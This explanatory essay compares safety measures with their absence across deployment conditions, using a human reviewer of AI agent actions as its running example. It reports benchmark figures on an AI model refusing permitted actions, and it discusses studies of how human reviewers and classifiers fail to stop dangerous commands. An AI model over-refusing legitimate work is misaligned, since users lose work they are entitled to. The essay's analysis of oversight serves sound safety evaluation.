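# Does a safety measure do no harm anywhere? Comparing it with its absence across deployment conditions and unknown parameters

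## What it means to compare a safety measure with its absence

A safety measure is something added to a system, or to the setting in which it runs, to make outcomes safer. Examples include speed limiters on lorries, filters on a chatbot's answers and second signatures on bank transfers. Evaluators call such a measure an *intervention* and whatever would happen without it the *baseline*. An intervention that prevents many accidents in one place may only cause delay in another, or even make matters worse. Anyone deciding whether to adopt it has to work out how its benefit over the baseline varies from place to place, and how much weight to give to the places where that benefit is negative.

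People disagree about whether a measure should have to do no harm in any of those places. The dispute has no founding text, and its arguments come from decision theory, game theory, statistics, robust optimisation (the search for plans that still work under the worst values of unknown quantities) and, more recently, AI safety.

### A reviewer for an AI agent

AI agents are programs built on language models that act on a user's behalf by running commands, editing files and deploying code. A common precaution is to require a person's approval before the agent acts. Human checks of some kind are widespread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

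In the simplest case, one reviewer must approve every action of one agent. The intervention is the reviewer. Unless stated otherwise, the baseline is the same agent with the same users and tasks, but without the reviewer.

Comparisons with other baselines measure different things. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) compute the "uplift" of an AI assistant as the risk with a safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. This difference is relevant to whether to release the assistant. Measuring what the safeguards contribute requires comparing the safeguarded assistant with the same assistant without them, a case that Clymer and colleagues also model.

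Six quantities decide whether the reviewer is worth having. The values are invented and the units arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of the agent's actions that are harmful | varies |
| t | share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops | 0.8 |
| f | share of legitimate actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks | 0.05 |
| L | cost of a harmful action that goes through | 100 |
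| c | cost of blocking a legitimate action | 2 |
| k | cost of one review | 0.1 |

Out of every action the agent proposes, a fraction p is harmful and the reviewer stops a fraction t of those, which saves ptL on average. A fraction 1 − p is legitimate and the reviewer blocks a fraction f of those, at an average cost of (1 − p)fc. Every action, harmful or not, costs k to review. The benefit per action is therefore

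B = ptL − (1 − p)fc − k

and with the values in the table

B = 80p − 0.1(1 − p) − 0.1 = 80.1p − 0.2.

B reaches zero when p is about 0.25%, or one harmful action in every 400. Below that share, the agent's users would do better without the reviewer.

| Share of harmful actions (p) | Harm prevented | Cost of wrong blocks | Cost of reviewing | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
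| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| 0.25% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.60 |
| 5% | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +3.81 |

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces a formula of this shape back to Peirce, who scored a prediction method by the profit from its correct alarms minus the loss from its false ones, divided by the number of cases. Medical statisticians now use a descendant of it, net benefit, to judge diagnostic tests. They infer how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm from the lowest risk at which a patient would accept a procedure. In the example in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower one, in effect treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a reviewer for whom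 L is fifty times c should block an action once the chance that it is harmful passes roughly 2%.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related quantity in AI safety. It describes an automated code reviewer at OpenAI whose comments are each meant to maximise the expected cost saved if the comment is correct, minus the cost for a person to verify it, minus the expected cost of a false alarm. This quantity is calculated per comment, so it leaves out the resources the reviewer uses on code it doesn't comment on, whereas B includes every action.

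The costs are the least certain part of any such calculation. A dataset can yield the frequency of a harmful event, but *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that the costs of the event and of the intervention have to come from domain knowledge, published estimates or assumption. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) studies guards that decide which of an agent's actions to send to a person for review. He assigns a cost of 50 to letting through an action that the guard should have stopped and a cost of 1 to a false alarm. At that ratio, the policy with the lowest total cost on his 125 deliberately difficult actions was to send nearly all of them to the reviewer. Turan says that he chose the ratio and that a less extreme one would change the result.

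### From one deployment to a region

The table above varies only p, but in practice an evaluator has to consider a range of values for several of the quantities, for two reasons. A *deployment condition* is a feature of use that differs between deployments, such as the users, the tasks or the other agents present. An agent that tidies spreadsheets will propose harmful actions at a different rate from one that reads hostile web pages, so p depends on deployment conditions. An *uncertain parameter* has a definite value that the evaluator does not know, such as how often a given reviewer catches harmful actions.

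The *region* is the set of all combinations of conditions and parameter values that an evaluator claims to cover. At each point in the region, B is the expected outcome with the intervention minus the expected outcome under the baseline. The *strict no-harm criterion* requires B ≥ 0 at every point, and the *harm region* is the part of the region where B is negative.

For the reviewer, the edge of the harm region is at p = (fc + k) / (tL + fc). If the reviewer catches fewer dangerous actions, the agent must be more dangerous for review to be worthwhile, and real reviewers may catch far fewer than the 0.8 in the example. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a model that decides which actions to allow and which to block. Anthropic paid 1,053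 testers to work through a coding session in which it had replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

With those rates in the formula and everything else unchanged, the break-even share of harmful actions rises from 0.25% to 1.5% for the average tester and to 3.9% for the tired one. The rates deserve some caution, because Anthropic published them to explain a change to its own product and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Even so, the gap between 0.8 and 0.136 is wide enough to make a beneficial measure harmful over much of a plausible region.

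The fall within a session also shows that t varies with the number of reviews the intervention requires, even for the same person. Turan simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then becomes less reliable. With that number set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, and 42% got through when it sent 64% of actions. He stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people.

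An evaluator also can't rely on asking the reviewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects. Measuring t on a collection of harmful requests can mislead too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) argues that a monitor can catch far more in such a test than it adds, because the model would have refused many of the same requests unaided. For B, both p and t should refer only to harm that the baseline would have let through.

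### When there is nothing to prevent

At p = 0 the reviewer loses 0.2 per action: 0.1 from wrongly blocked actions and 0.1 from the reviews. Detecting danger better would not reduce this loss, because t drops out of the formula. Any intervention that causes some loss wherever it operates likewise fails the strict criterion if the region contains even one point with nothing to prevent, however much good it does elsewhere.

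An evaluator can leave such points out of the region, but this requires a reason to believe that no deployment is that safe. The evaluator can also allow a *tolerance*, the largest loss against the baseline that they agree to treat as no harm. Or the designers can change the intervention so that it doesn't interfere when there is nothing to prevent.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI for a coding agent redesigned to run most actions inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with limited permissions, and to seek approval only to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. An automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7.

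If those 7 were the only harmful actions, then under the example's invented costs and with its human reviewer, reviewing all 10,000 actions gives p = 0.07% and a total loss of about 1,440 units. Reviewing only the 720 gives p = 0.97% and a total gain of about 417 units. The narrower intervention is better, but it still fails the strict criterion if the region includes a batch of 720 with no harmful actions, because reviewing that batch would lose 144 units and prevent no harm.

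### What the outcome measure counts

Now suppose that the reviewer behaves as before, but the evaluator counts only the harm prevented and ignores the reviewer's other two effects. B is then just its first term, ptL, which cannot be negative, so the reviewer passes the strict criterion at every point of any region. The exhausted reviewer who catches one dangerous command in twenty passes too.

Counting safety alone also gives the highest possible score to a reviewer who blocks every action, because t is then 1. But the net benefit of blocking everything is 102p − 2, which is negative whenever fewer than about 2% of actions are harmful. Medical statisticians routinely guard against this error. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a classifier adds value only if its net benefit exceeds both that of treating every patient and that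 of treating none. The reviewer in the example does better than blocking nothing when p is above 0.25%, and better than blocking everything when p is below about 8.2%. The strict criterion compares a measure only with blocking nothing, so a measure can satisfy it and still be a poor choice.

The difference shows up in published evaluations. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, tested thirteen language models as agents over long interactions and recorded separately how often each completed a prohibited action and how often it refused a permitted one. Claude Opus 4.6 completed prohibited actions in 4% of the relevant cases, the second-lowest rate, but it over-refused in 17% and ranked seventh on the benchmark's overall calibration score. Llama-3.3-70B ranked second, with a somewhat higher rate of unsafe completion (7%) but fewer over-refusals (10%). These comparisons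 are between models, not between a measure and its absence, but an evaluator who looked at only one of the two rates would make the same kind of mistake. Systems with similar accuracy can also differ in how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions two systems that differed by 0.3 points in unaided accuracy but needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability.

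It can be reasonable to count safety alone. Clymer and colleagues' model estimates expected damage and has no term for legitimate requests that the safeguards block. Expected damage is the right quantity for their aim, which is to show that risk stays below a threshold. With a safety-only measure, the evaluator also doesn't have to weigh blocked actions and catastrophes on a common scale, and a large amount of convenience can't outweigh a small amount of serious harm.

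But the costs left out tend to lead to harm. Trębacz and colleagues observe in their work on auto-review that frequent approval requests drive users to a mode with no enforced restrictions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking for approval. ptL stays above zero only because the formula assumes the reviewer never makes the agent's users less careful. On balance, net benefit is the safer default for judging whether a measure does harm, provided the evaluator reports the harm prevented and the costs separately so that readers can recalculate it with their own values of L and c.

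### Harm on average, harm somewhere, harm to someone

"The measure does no harm" can mean three things. Suppose p ranges from 0 to 1%, deployments are spread evenly over that range, and the reviewer is as described. The average of B is then +0.2 per action, so the reviewer does no harm *on average*. But it is false that the reviewer does no harm *at each condition*, because the quarter of deployments with p below 0.25% are worse off with it. Unlike the claim about each condition, the average also depends on an assumption about how deployments are spread. If enough of them were near the safe end of the range, the average would be negative, even though B at each value of p would be unchanged.

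The remaining claim, that the measure does no harm *to any individual*, is stronger still. At p = 1% the reviewer is well worth having, with B at +0.6, but only 8 of every 1,000 actions benefit from the review. It blocks between 49 and 50 legitimate ones, and the rest bear the burden of a review that changes nothing. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports a real example of this pattern, in a method for correcting a model's output when part of its input is missing. The method lowered the average loss on one benchmark, although about a third of the corrections it applied did harm.

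Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, explain why averages cannot settle whether an individual is harmed, even within a narrow subgroup. An average compares outcomes between two groups, whereas individual harm depends on two outcomes for the same person, only one of which can be observed, even in a randomised trial. The strict criterion does not require both outcomes for the same person, because B is an expectation at each point of the region. If no individual is worse off, B is nowhere negative, and if B is nowhere negative, its average is not negative, but the converse of each statement does not hold.

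There are three competing views on what to require of B. The first is that an intervention should do no harm anywhere, so B must be zero or more at every point of the region. This rules out the reviewer for any region that includes p = 0. The second is that gains can offset losses. Each point gets a weight for how likely or how important it is, and the reviewer is adopted if the weighted sum of B is positive. The third is that a negative B is acceptable within a stated tolerance, or that the reviewer should be withdrawn from deployments where the evidence suggests that the agent does better alone.

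## How the benefit is mapped over a region

To apply any of these views, an evaluator has to know where B is negative and by how much. For the reviewer, the formula gives the answer directly. Most interventions have no such formula, so the evaluator estimates B at a sample of points, by simulation or experiment, and infers its value elsewhere from those estimates.

### Choosing the variables and their ranges

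The evaluator first decides which quantities to use as axes of the map and which to average over at each point. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of climate-economy models, distinguishes uncertain parameters from risk, which concerns a random variable with a known probability distribution. Whether an agent's next action is harmful is a risk in this sense, and B averages over it because B is an expectation. The reviewer's catch rate t is an uncertain parameter. Averaging over t would hide that the reviewer helps at some values and harms at others, so t gets its own axis, as do the deployment conditions.

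Each axis then needs a range that the evaluator can defend. Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025), in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, tested energy policies in a power-sector model covering 71 regions. They took the range for solar construction times, half a year to three years, from published work. For the rate at which solar power loses market value as its share grows, they found little quantitative research outside Europe and the United States, so they widened the range to avoid overstating what is known. They also used a single parameter to vary the discount rates of all regions and technologies together. This reduces the number of axes but excludes cases in which the rates change differently across regions or technologies.

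A range that is too narrow can make an intervention look safer than it is. Even a range as wide as 0.2 to 0.95 for the reviewer's t leaves out the average tester in Anthropic's study, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Wider ranges also do not address what Burton and colleagues call structural uncertainty, the possibility that the model's relationships differ from those in the real system. If reviewers tire as requests accumulate, a model with a constant t is wrong whatever value t takes. The usual remedy is to compare several models, although differences in structure can make their results hard to reconcile.

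### Sampling the region

The simplest design is a grid. Ten values for each of two variables make 100 points, but ten values for each of the six quantities in the reviewer example make a million. With a Latin hypercube, the number of points need not grow with the number of variables. To place n points, the evaluator divides the range of each variable into n equal intervals and puts one point in each interval. With 200 points, every variable takes 200 different values, whereas a two-dimensional grid of about the same size has only 14 values of each. The points are spread evenly over the range of each variable, but not necessarily over combinations of variables. Points along a diagonal would satisfy the definition and leave two corners of the map empty, so analysts often generate many Latin hypercubes and keep one whose points are well apart.

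*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) uses the measure J = n^(1/k) to judge whether a sample is dense enough, where n is the number of runs and k the number of variables. J is the number of values each variable would take if the n points formed a grid. The study's 200 runs with three variables give a J of 5.8. The suggested minimum is between 1.5 and 3, based on subjective judgement. With 17 variables, a J of 3 would take about 129 million runs.

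When each run is slow, analysts replace the simulator with an emulator, a statistical approximation trained on a limited number of simulator runs. Burton and colleagues use emulators to predict the results of policies in thousands of scenarios that would have taken too long to simulate. The emulator's errors carry over into the map, so they check the emulator against the simulator first.

Varying one quantity at a time while holding the others at their best estimates can miss harm altogether, though it takes less computation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a long-term water plan for part of southern California that analysts tested in 200 simulated futures with six uncertain parameters. The plan was vulnerable to high costs only when three conditions occurred together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it that reaches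 the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than planners expected.

### Running each point with and without the intervention

At every sampled point, the evaluator runs the system once with the intervention and once without it, and subtracts. Call the two outcomes U1 and U0, so that B is the expected value of U1 − U0. Both outcomes vary by chance, and the variance of their difference is

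Var(U1 − U0) = Var U1 + Var U0 − 2Cov(U1, U0)

If the two runs are independent, the covariance is zero and the noise in one adds to the noise in the other. In *matched* runs, both versions face the same tasks and the same random events. A batch that happens to contain many harmful actions then leads to worse outcomes both with and without the reviewer, so the covariance is positive, and subtracting the outcomes removes the noise they share.

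With the costs used earlier, B is about +0.05 per action for a reviewer who catches half of harmful actions (t = 0.5) in a deployment where 0.5% of actions are harmful. The variance per action is 25.1 with the reviewer and 49.8 without, and the covariance under matching is 24.8, so the variance of the difference is about 75 for independent runs and 25 for matched ones. For a standard error of half of B, an evaluator needs about 117,000 actions in each version with independent runs and about 39,000 with matched ones. Matching saves more when the intervention changes fewer outcomes. For a reviewer who catches only a fifth of harmful actions, matching cuts the variance of the difference to about a ninth.

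The two runs should be matched on chance events, but not on anything the intervention itself changes. If approval prompts make users careless, the carelessness is an effect of the reviewer, and a simulation that forces users to behave identically in both runs leaves that effect out of B. Matching is also difficult in long tasks, because one blocked action can send an agent down a different path, after which the two runs have less and less in common. Outside a simulation, evaluators can't replay the same moment. They can give both versions the same tasks, but this removes only the noise that comes from the tasks.

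### Marking the points and refining the boundary

The evaluator now has an estimate of B at each point, with a confidence interval around it. A point counts as *help* if the whole interval lies above zero, *harm* if the whole interval lies below zero, and *undecided* if the interval contains zero. An evaluator who has agreed on a tolerance compares the interval with the tolerated loss instead of zero.

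Undecided points cluster along the boundary of the harm region, because the number of runs needed to determine the sign of B grows with the inverse square of B. At t = 0.5, about 180 matched actions reduce the standard error to half of B when p = 5%, but 39,000 are needed when p = 0.5%. Exactly on the boundary, B is zero and no number of runs is enough. Placing new points on either side of the suspected boundary is therefore more useful than continuing to rerun the old ones.

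Torres Lahoz and colleagues tried an automatic version of this. They tested how more vegetation along four walking routes in Greater Copenhagen changed the stress that a statistical model predicted for walkers. They varied the share of buildings in view, the share of people in view and the walker's extraversion, and ran the model at the same 200 combinations of these values with and without the extra vegetation. Depending on the route, the vegetation raised predicted stress at 19 to 34 of the 200 combinations, which they counted as harmful.

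For the route with 19 harmful points, they then tried to recover the map from fewer runs. They began with 100 points and added 50 more, each inside or on the edge of the area where an emulator currently predicted harm. The resulting map classified 192 of the original 200 points correctly. A variant that sampled only on the edge got 188 right. A map showing no harm anywhere would have got 181 right, so the share of the 19 harmful points found is a better measure of the method than overall accuracy.

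### The reviewer in two dimensions

Sampling is unnecessary for the reviewer. If t varies and the other values stay the same as before, B = 100pt + 0.1p − 0.2. The table gives B for a weak, a middling and a strong reviewer.

| Share of harmful actions (p) | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.95 | Sign of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.10 | harm at every t |
| 0.3% | −0.14 | −0.05 | +0.09 | depends on t |
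| 0.5% | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.28 | depends on t |
| 0.8% | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.56 | depends on t |
| 1.5% | +0.10 | +0.55 | +1.23 | help at every t |

The map has three zones. B is negative below p = 0.21%, even for the best reviewer in the range, and positive above p = 1.0%, even for the worst. Between these values, the sign of B depends on t.

Every point in the middle zone has a definite sign, but the evaluator can't tell which because they don't know how good the reviewer is. More simulation would not help, as it could with the undecided points of a noisy experiment. Measuring t would shrink the zone, for instance by planting dangerous commands among ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewer stops. About 380 planted commands would measure a catch rate near 0.55 to within five percentage points. If the result were 0.5 to 0.6, the middle zone would shrink from 0.21–1.0% to 0.33–0.40%,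 less than a tenth of its former width.

Measuring p shows where a particular deployment falls on the map, though it doesn't narrow the middle zone. If the deployment falls outside that zone, the evaluator can tell whether the measure does harm without knowing t. Inside the zone, knowing p reduces what the evaluator has to find out. At p = 0.5%, they need only establish whether the reviewer catches more than about 40% of harmful actions.

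These zones depend on the range chosen for t. The upper edge of the middle zone is the break-even point of the worst reviewer in the range, so including reviewers like Anthropic's testers would raise that edge well above 1.0%.

### Describing the harm region in simple rules

A reader can see the harm region on a map of two variables but not of ten, so with ten the evaluator has to describe the region in words. A method for doing this grew out of Robust Decision Making (RDM), an approach to planning under deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or its probabilities.

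RDM began in the early 1990s at RAND, an American research organisation. By their own account, Lempert and Popper were working separately on problems such as climate change and the transition of eastern European countries to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how an imperfect computer model could still inform a decision. The three described the approach in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. In RDM, analysts start with a plan, run the model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for the assumptions that separate the runs in which the plan does well from those in which it does badly. They then revise the plan and test it again. In a conventional analysis, they would instead start with a forecast and look for the best plan under it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends the same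 kind of stress test for the safety policies of leading AI developers, arguing that these policies assume prevention will succeed.

*Scenario discovery* is the search for the assumptions that separate good runs from bad ones. Studies define a bad run differently. The California analysts counted a future as a failure if the water plan cost at least 20% more than the best estimate. Other studies measure the distance from the best available option, which is the quantity used in minimax regret. A map of harm has to mark a point as bad when B is negative, as the Copenhagen study did, because a plan can do badly by either of the other definitions and still be much better than doing nothing.

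The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box that contains every sampled point. For each variable, it tests cutting a thin slice off the top or the bottom of the range, for example the tenth of the points with the highest values of p. It makes whichever cut leaves the box with the highest proportion of harmful points, then repeats this on the smaller box until few points remain. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut removes few points. The final box can be written as a rule such as "p is below 0.4%". If harmful points remain outside, the analyst can set aside the points already in the box and run the algorithm again to find another box.

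*Coverage* and *density* measure how well a box fits. Coverage is the share of all harmful points that lie inside the box, and density is the share of points inside the box that are harmful. *REDS* (2019) equates coverage with recall and density with precision, the standard measures for a classifier. It estimates both on points that were not used to find the box, because a box that fits noise in its own sample would otherwise look better than it is.

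Coverage and density usually pull against each other, as the reviewer map shows if p and t are spread evenly over their ranges.

| Rule for the harm region | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.21% | 51% | 100% |
| p below 0.4% | 80% | 83% |
| p below 1.0% | 100% | 41% |

No rule of this kind scores 100% on both, because the true boundary is a curve and the sides of a box are straight. PRIM returns the whole sequence of boxes, and the analyst chooses one. An analyst who wants to be sure of avoiding harm will favour coverage, but will then go without the reviewer in many deployments where the reviewer would have helped.

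A rule must also be short enough to use. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software package, gives an example in which 89 of 882 simulated cases were of interest. The last box PRIM found had a density of 100%, but it contained only 45 of the 89 cases and placed limits on six variables. A decision tree, the main alternative to PRIM, often achieves better coverage and density, but Torres Lahoz and colleagues prefer PRIM because the tree tends to split the harm region into too many pieces to use.

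On the Copenhagen route with 19 harmful points, PRIM found a rule that covers 17 of them: buildings fill more than 17.3% of the view, and the walker's extraversion score is above 3.80, against an average of 3.12 in the original data. The rule is easy to check, but it can be no better than the stress model it is based on. That model was trained on ratings from 20 volunteers who watched street videos from Lisbon, and it explained about half of the variation in those ratings. Its average error was 1.14 points, while the largest reduction in stress it predicted on this route was about 0.6. Errors about individuals partly cancel in an average, but a model trained on Lisbon could be wrong about Copenhagen in the same direction every time.

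### Terrorism insurance with and without a federal guarantee

A RAND study of American terrorism insurance applied RDM to a question of the same form as B. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism for commercial property. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government would compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of all sizes. When the Act came up for renewal in 2007, a central concern was whether it cost taxpayers money or saved it. The intervention was renewing the Act, and the baseline was letting it lapse.

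The Act could save money because a government often pays after a disaster. Without the Act, fewer owners would have insurance, and a future Congress might compensate those who had none. RAND's model projected the costs to taxpayers, insurers and property owners under different assumptions about attacks, the insurance market and Congress. The analysts took the likelihood of attacks from a commercial risk-modelling firm. They had no good way to predict what Congress would do, so they varied the share of uninsured losses it would pay from 0 to 100%. They ran the model for thousands of combinations of values of 17 parameters.

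Lempert and colleagues report that two of the 17 factors mattered most to whether the Act saved money: the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay, and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of September 2001. When they mapped the results on these two axes, the Act saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the Act would be costly, but both had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. That assumption put their estimate at the very edge of the map, and almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay would have reversed their conclusion.

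Congress renewed the Act, and RAND says its own analysis contributed significantly to the debate. The methodological result is that a single best estimate had the wrong sign over most of the plausible range of one parameter, and that neither agency's method could represent uncertainty about that parameter.

The map shows expected annual cost, so each point averages over years with and without attacks. Claims Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007) explains that, for conventional attacks with losses under $40 billion, the government typically pays less under the Act than it saves in compensation. According to ProgramBusiness' *RAND Says TRIA Backstop Good for Insurance Marketplace Taxpayers*, the average cost falls because the study assumes that larger attacks are far rarer than smaller ones. The Act can therefore save taxpayers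 money on average and still leave them with a heavy loss after a very large attack. Taxpayer cost is also little guide to how well the Act works. *Evaluating Alternatives for Renewing TRIA in an Uncertain World* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2008) found that the Act produced good results for conventional attacks but did not deal effectively with the risks of nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological ones.

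### What a map should report

Readers of a map will want to know how large the harm region is, how bad the worst loss in it is, and how likely a deployment is to fall inside it. Any of these figures can mislead on its own.

The share of the map where the reviewer does harm depends on where the evaluator sets the map's edges. With t between 0.2 and 0.95, that share is 41% if p runs from 0 to 1%, 21% if it runs to 2%, and 8% if it runs to 5%. The reviewer is the same in all three cases, but it looks safer when the map includes more dangerous deployments.

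The worst loss avoids this problem because it is 0.2 per action in all three regions, at p = 0. But it describes a single point, and doesn't show whether any real deployment is that safe or whether the loss is typical of the harm region. An intervention that loses 0.2 in one remote corner has the same worst loss as one that loses 0.2 almost everywhere.

Likelihood depends on how actual deployments are distributed, which neither of the other figures reflects. If nine out of ten deployments have a p below 0.2%, the reviewer makes at least nine out of ten worse off, even on the map where the harm region covers only 8% of the area. Likelihood does not measure severity, so an intervention that wastes a few seconds in a tenth of deployments scores the same as one that causes a disaster in a tenth of them.

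Likelihood is also the hardest of the three to estimate, particularly before anyone has deployed the system. An evaluator without a credible distribution can instead report, as in RDM, what a reader would have to believe for the conclusion to change. Suppose that some deployments have no harmful actions to prevent, and that in the rest 1% of actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 80% of them. The reviewer then does harm on average only if more than three-quarters of deployments have nothing to prevent. A reader may be able to judge whether that is plausible even without knowing the exact proportion. Publishing the sampled points, the ranges and the reasons for them lets others redo the calculation with their own assumptions.

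### Sampled maps and proofs

A sampled map gives evidence about the points the evaluator ran. The evaluator fills in the space between them by assuming that B changes smoothly, but a narrow region where the measure does harm can lie between two good results. A larger sample makes such a region less likely, but no finite sample can rule it out without some assumption like this.

A proof can cover every value in a region, which even a million-point grid over all six quantities cannot do. In the reviewer's formula, B = ptL − (1 − p)fc − k, B never falls when p, t or L rises and never rises when f, c or k rises. If the region sets a separate range for each quantity, B is therefore lowest at the corner where p, t and L are at their minimum and f, c and k are at their maximum. If B is zero or more there, it is zero or more everywhere in the region. With the example's costs, the corner at p = 1%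 and t = 0.2 gives B = +0.001, so the reviewer passes the strict criterion for all higher values of p and t.

However, the proof holds for real deployments only as far as the formula describes them. The formula treats t as independent of the number of reviews. A real reviewer who starts at t = 0.2 and becomes less attentive over a long session would leave the region the proof covers and could do harm at p = 1%. Tests with real people over full sessions could detect that decline even if nobody had thought to model it, but only under the conditions tested.

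## The case for requiring no harm anywhere

The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory in which it is rational to be cautious in a way similar to forbidding any loss against the baseline, however small or unlikely. This matters because such a rule can look too cautious to be rational. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), first circulated in 1986, starts from Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't.

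This distinction has no interesting consequences in standard Bayesian theory. A rational person has a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world and chooses the option with the highest expected value, so they can compare any two options. Bewley drops the assumption that any two options can be compared, which economists call completeness. His decision maker has a set of distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set, so two options are incomparable when the distributions disagree about which is better.

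For incomparable options, Bewley adds an *inertia assumption*, under which a person stays with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative. Without it, an organisation that finds "reviewer" and "no reviewer" incomparable might pick between them haphazardly. It might install the reviewer, remove it and install it again, paying for each change. With inertia, it moves only when every distribution favours the move, so it never pays for a series of changes that leaves it where it began.

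### From unanimity to the strict criterion

Bewley wrote about investors and wage contracts and did not discuss safety measures, but his rule leads to the strict no-harm criterion if the set of distributions is as large as possible. Let the baseline be the status quo, the intervention the alternative, and each point x of a region with finitely many points a possible state. Under a distribution π, the expected benefit is

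E_π[B] = Σ π(x)B(x)

This is a weighted average of the values of B, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when π puts all its weight on the worst point. If the set contains every distribution over the region, then

min over π of E_π[B] = min over x of B(x)

The expected benefit is therefore zero or more under every distribution exactly when B is zero or more at every point. Requiring no harm anywhere is thus the same as requiring that all people, whatever their beliefs about the conditions and parameters, would calculate an expected benefit of zero or more.

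The match with Bewley's theorem is not exact. Bewley requires a strictly higher expected value, and each of his distributions gives every state some probability, so none puts all its probability on the worst point. The strict criterion is the limiting case, in which the probability on that point can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Bewley's rule is more permissive when the set of possible distributions is smaller. For the reviewer who stops 80% of harmful actions, B = 80.1p − 0.2. If p lies between 0 and 1%, and the evaluator knows only that at least half of deployments have a p of 0.5% or more, then the average p is at least 0.25%. The expected benefit is therefore positive, though it may be only slightly so, under every distribution the evaluator considers possible. Bewley's rule allows the reviewer, although the reviewer fails the strict criterion at p = 0. The strict criterion suits an evaluator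 who cannot rule out any distribution.

Bewley also treats inertia as optional. He calls it "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality" and grants that choosing an incomparable alternative would be equally rational. His theory shows that an evaluator may reasonably reject a measure that does harm somewhere, but further arguments are needed to show that they must.

### Doing without probabilities

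The strict criterion doesn't require an evaluator to assume how deployments will be spread over the region, because a measure that passes does no harm on average under any spread. Before deployment, evaluators often have no idea what the spread will be, and the usual advice is to form a subjective probability distribution anyway. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (2007), the economist Charles Manski objects that such a distribution is itself a form of knowledge, and that a decision maker may have no good basis for asserting one.

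The drawback is that few measures meet this requirement, since most do some harm even where there is nothing to prevent. If p runs from 0 to 5% and deployments are spread evenly across that range, the reviewer gains 1.8 per action on average, but it still fails because it loses 0.2 at one edge of the range.

Manski (2013) shares the premise about probabilities but criticises rules of this kind. In *Public Policy in an Uncertain World*, he considers a planner who knows how well an existing treatment works but knows only a range for how well a new one works. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, so a planner who follows it keeps everyone on the existing treatment unless the new one is certain to be better. Manski calls this "a strong form of *status quo deference*".

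Manski's example is the sentencing of boys under sixteen in Utah. When judges could decide whether to confine an offender, 39% of offenders committed no crime in the following two years. Without assumptions about how judges choose sentences or how offenders respond to them, the data show only that mandatory confinement would have produced a figure between 3% and 92%. Maximin keeps the judges' discretion because the lowest possible figure under mandatory confinement, 3%, is below 39%. It would do the same if the range ran from 38% to 92%. Manski objects that the rule entirely avoids the error of adopting a worse treatment but entirely ignores the error of keeping a worse one, and he sees no intrinsic reason to treat the two errors so differently.

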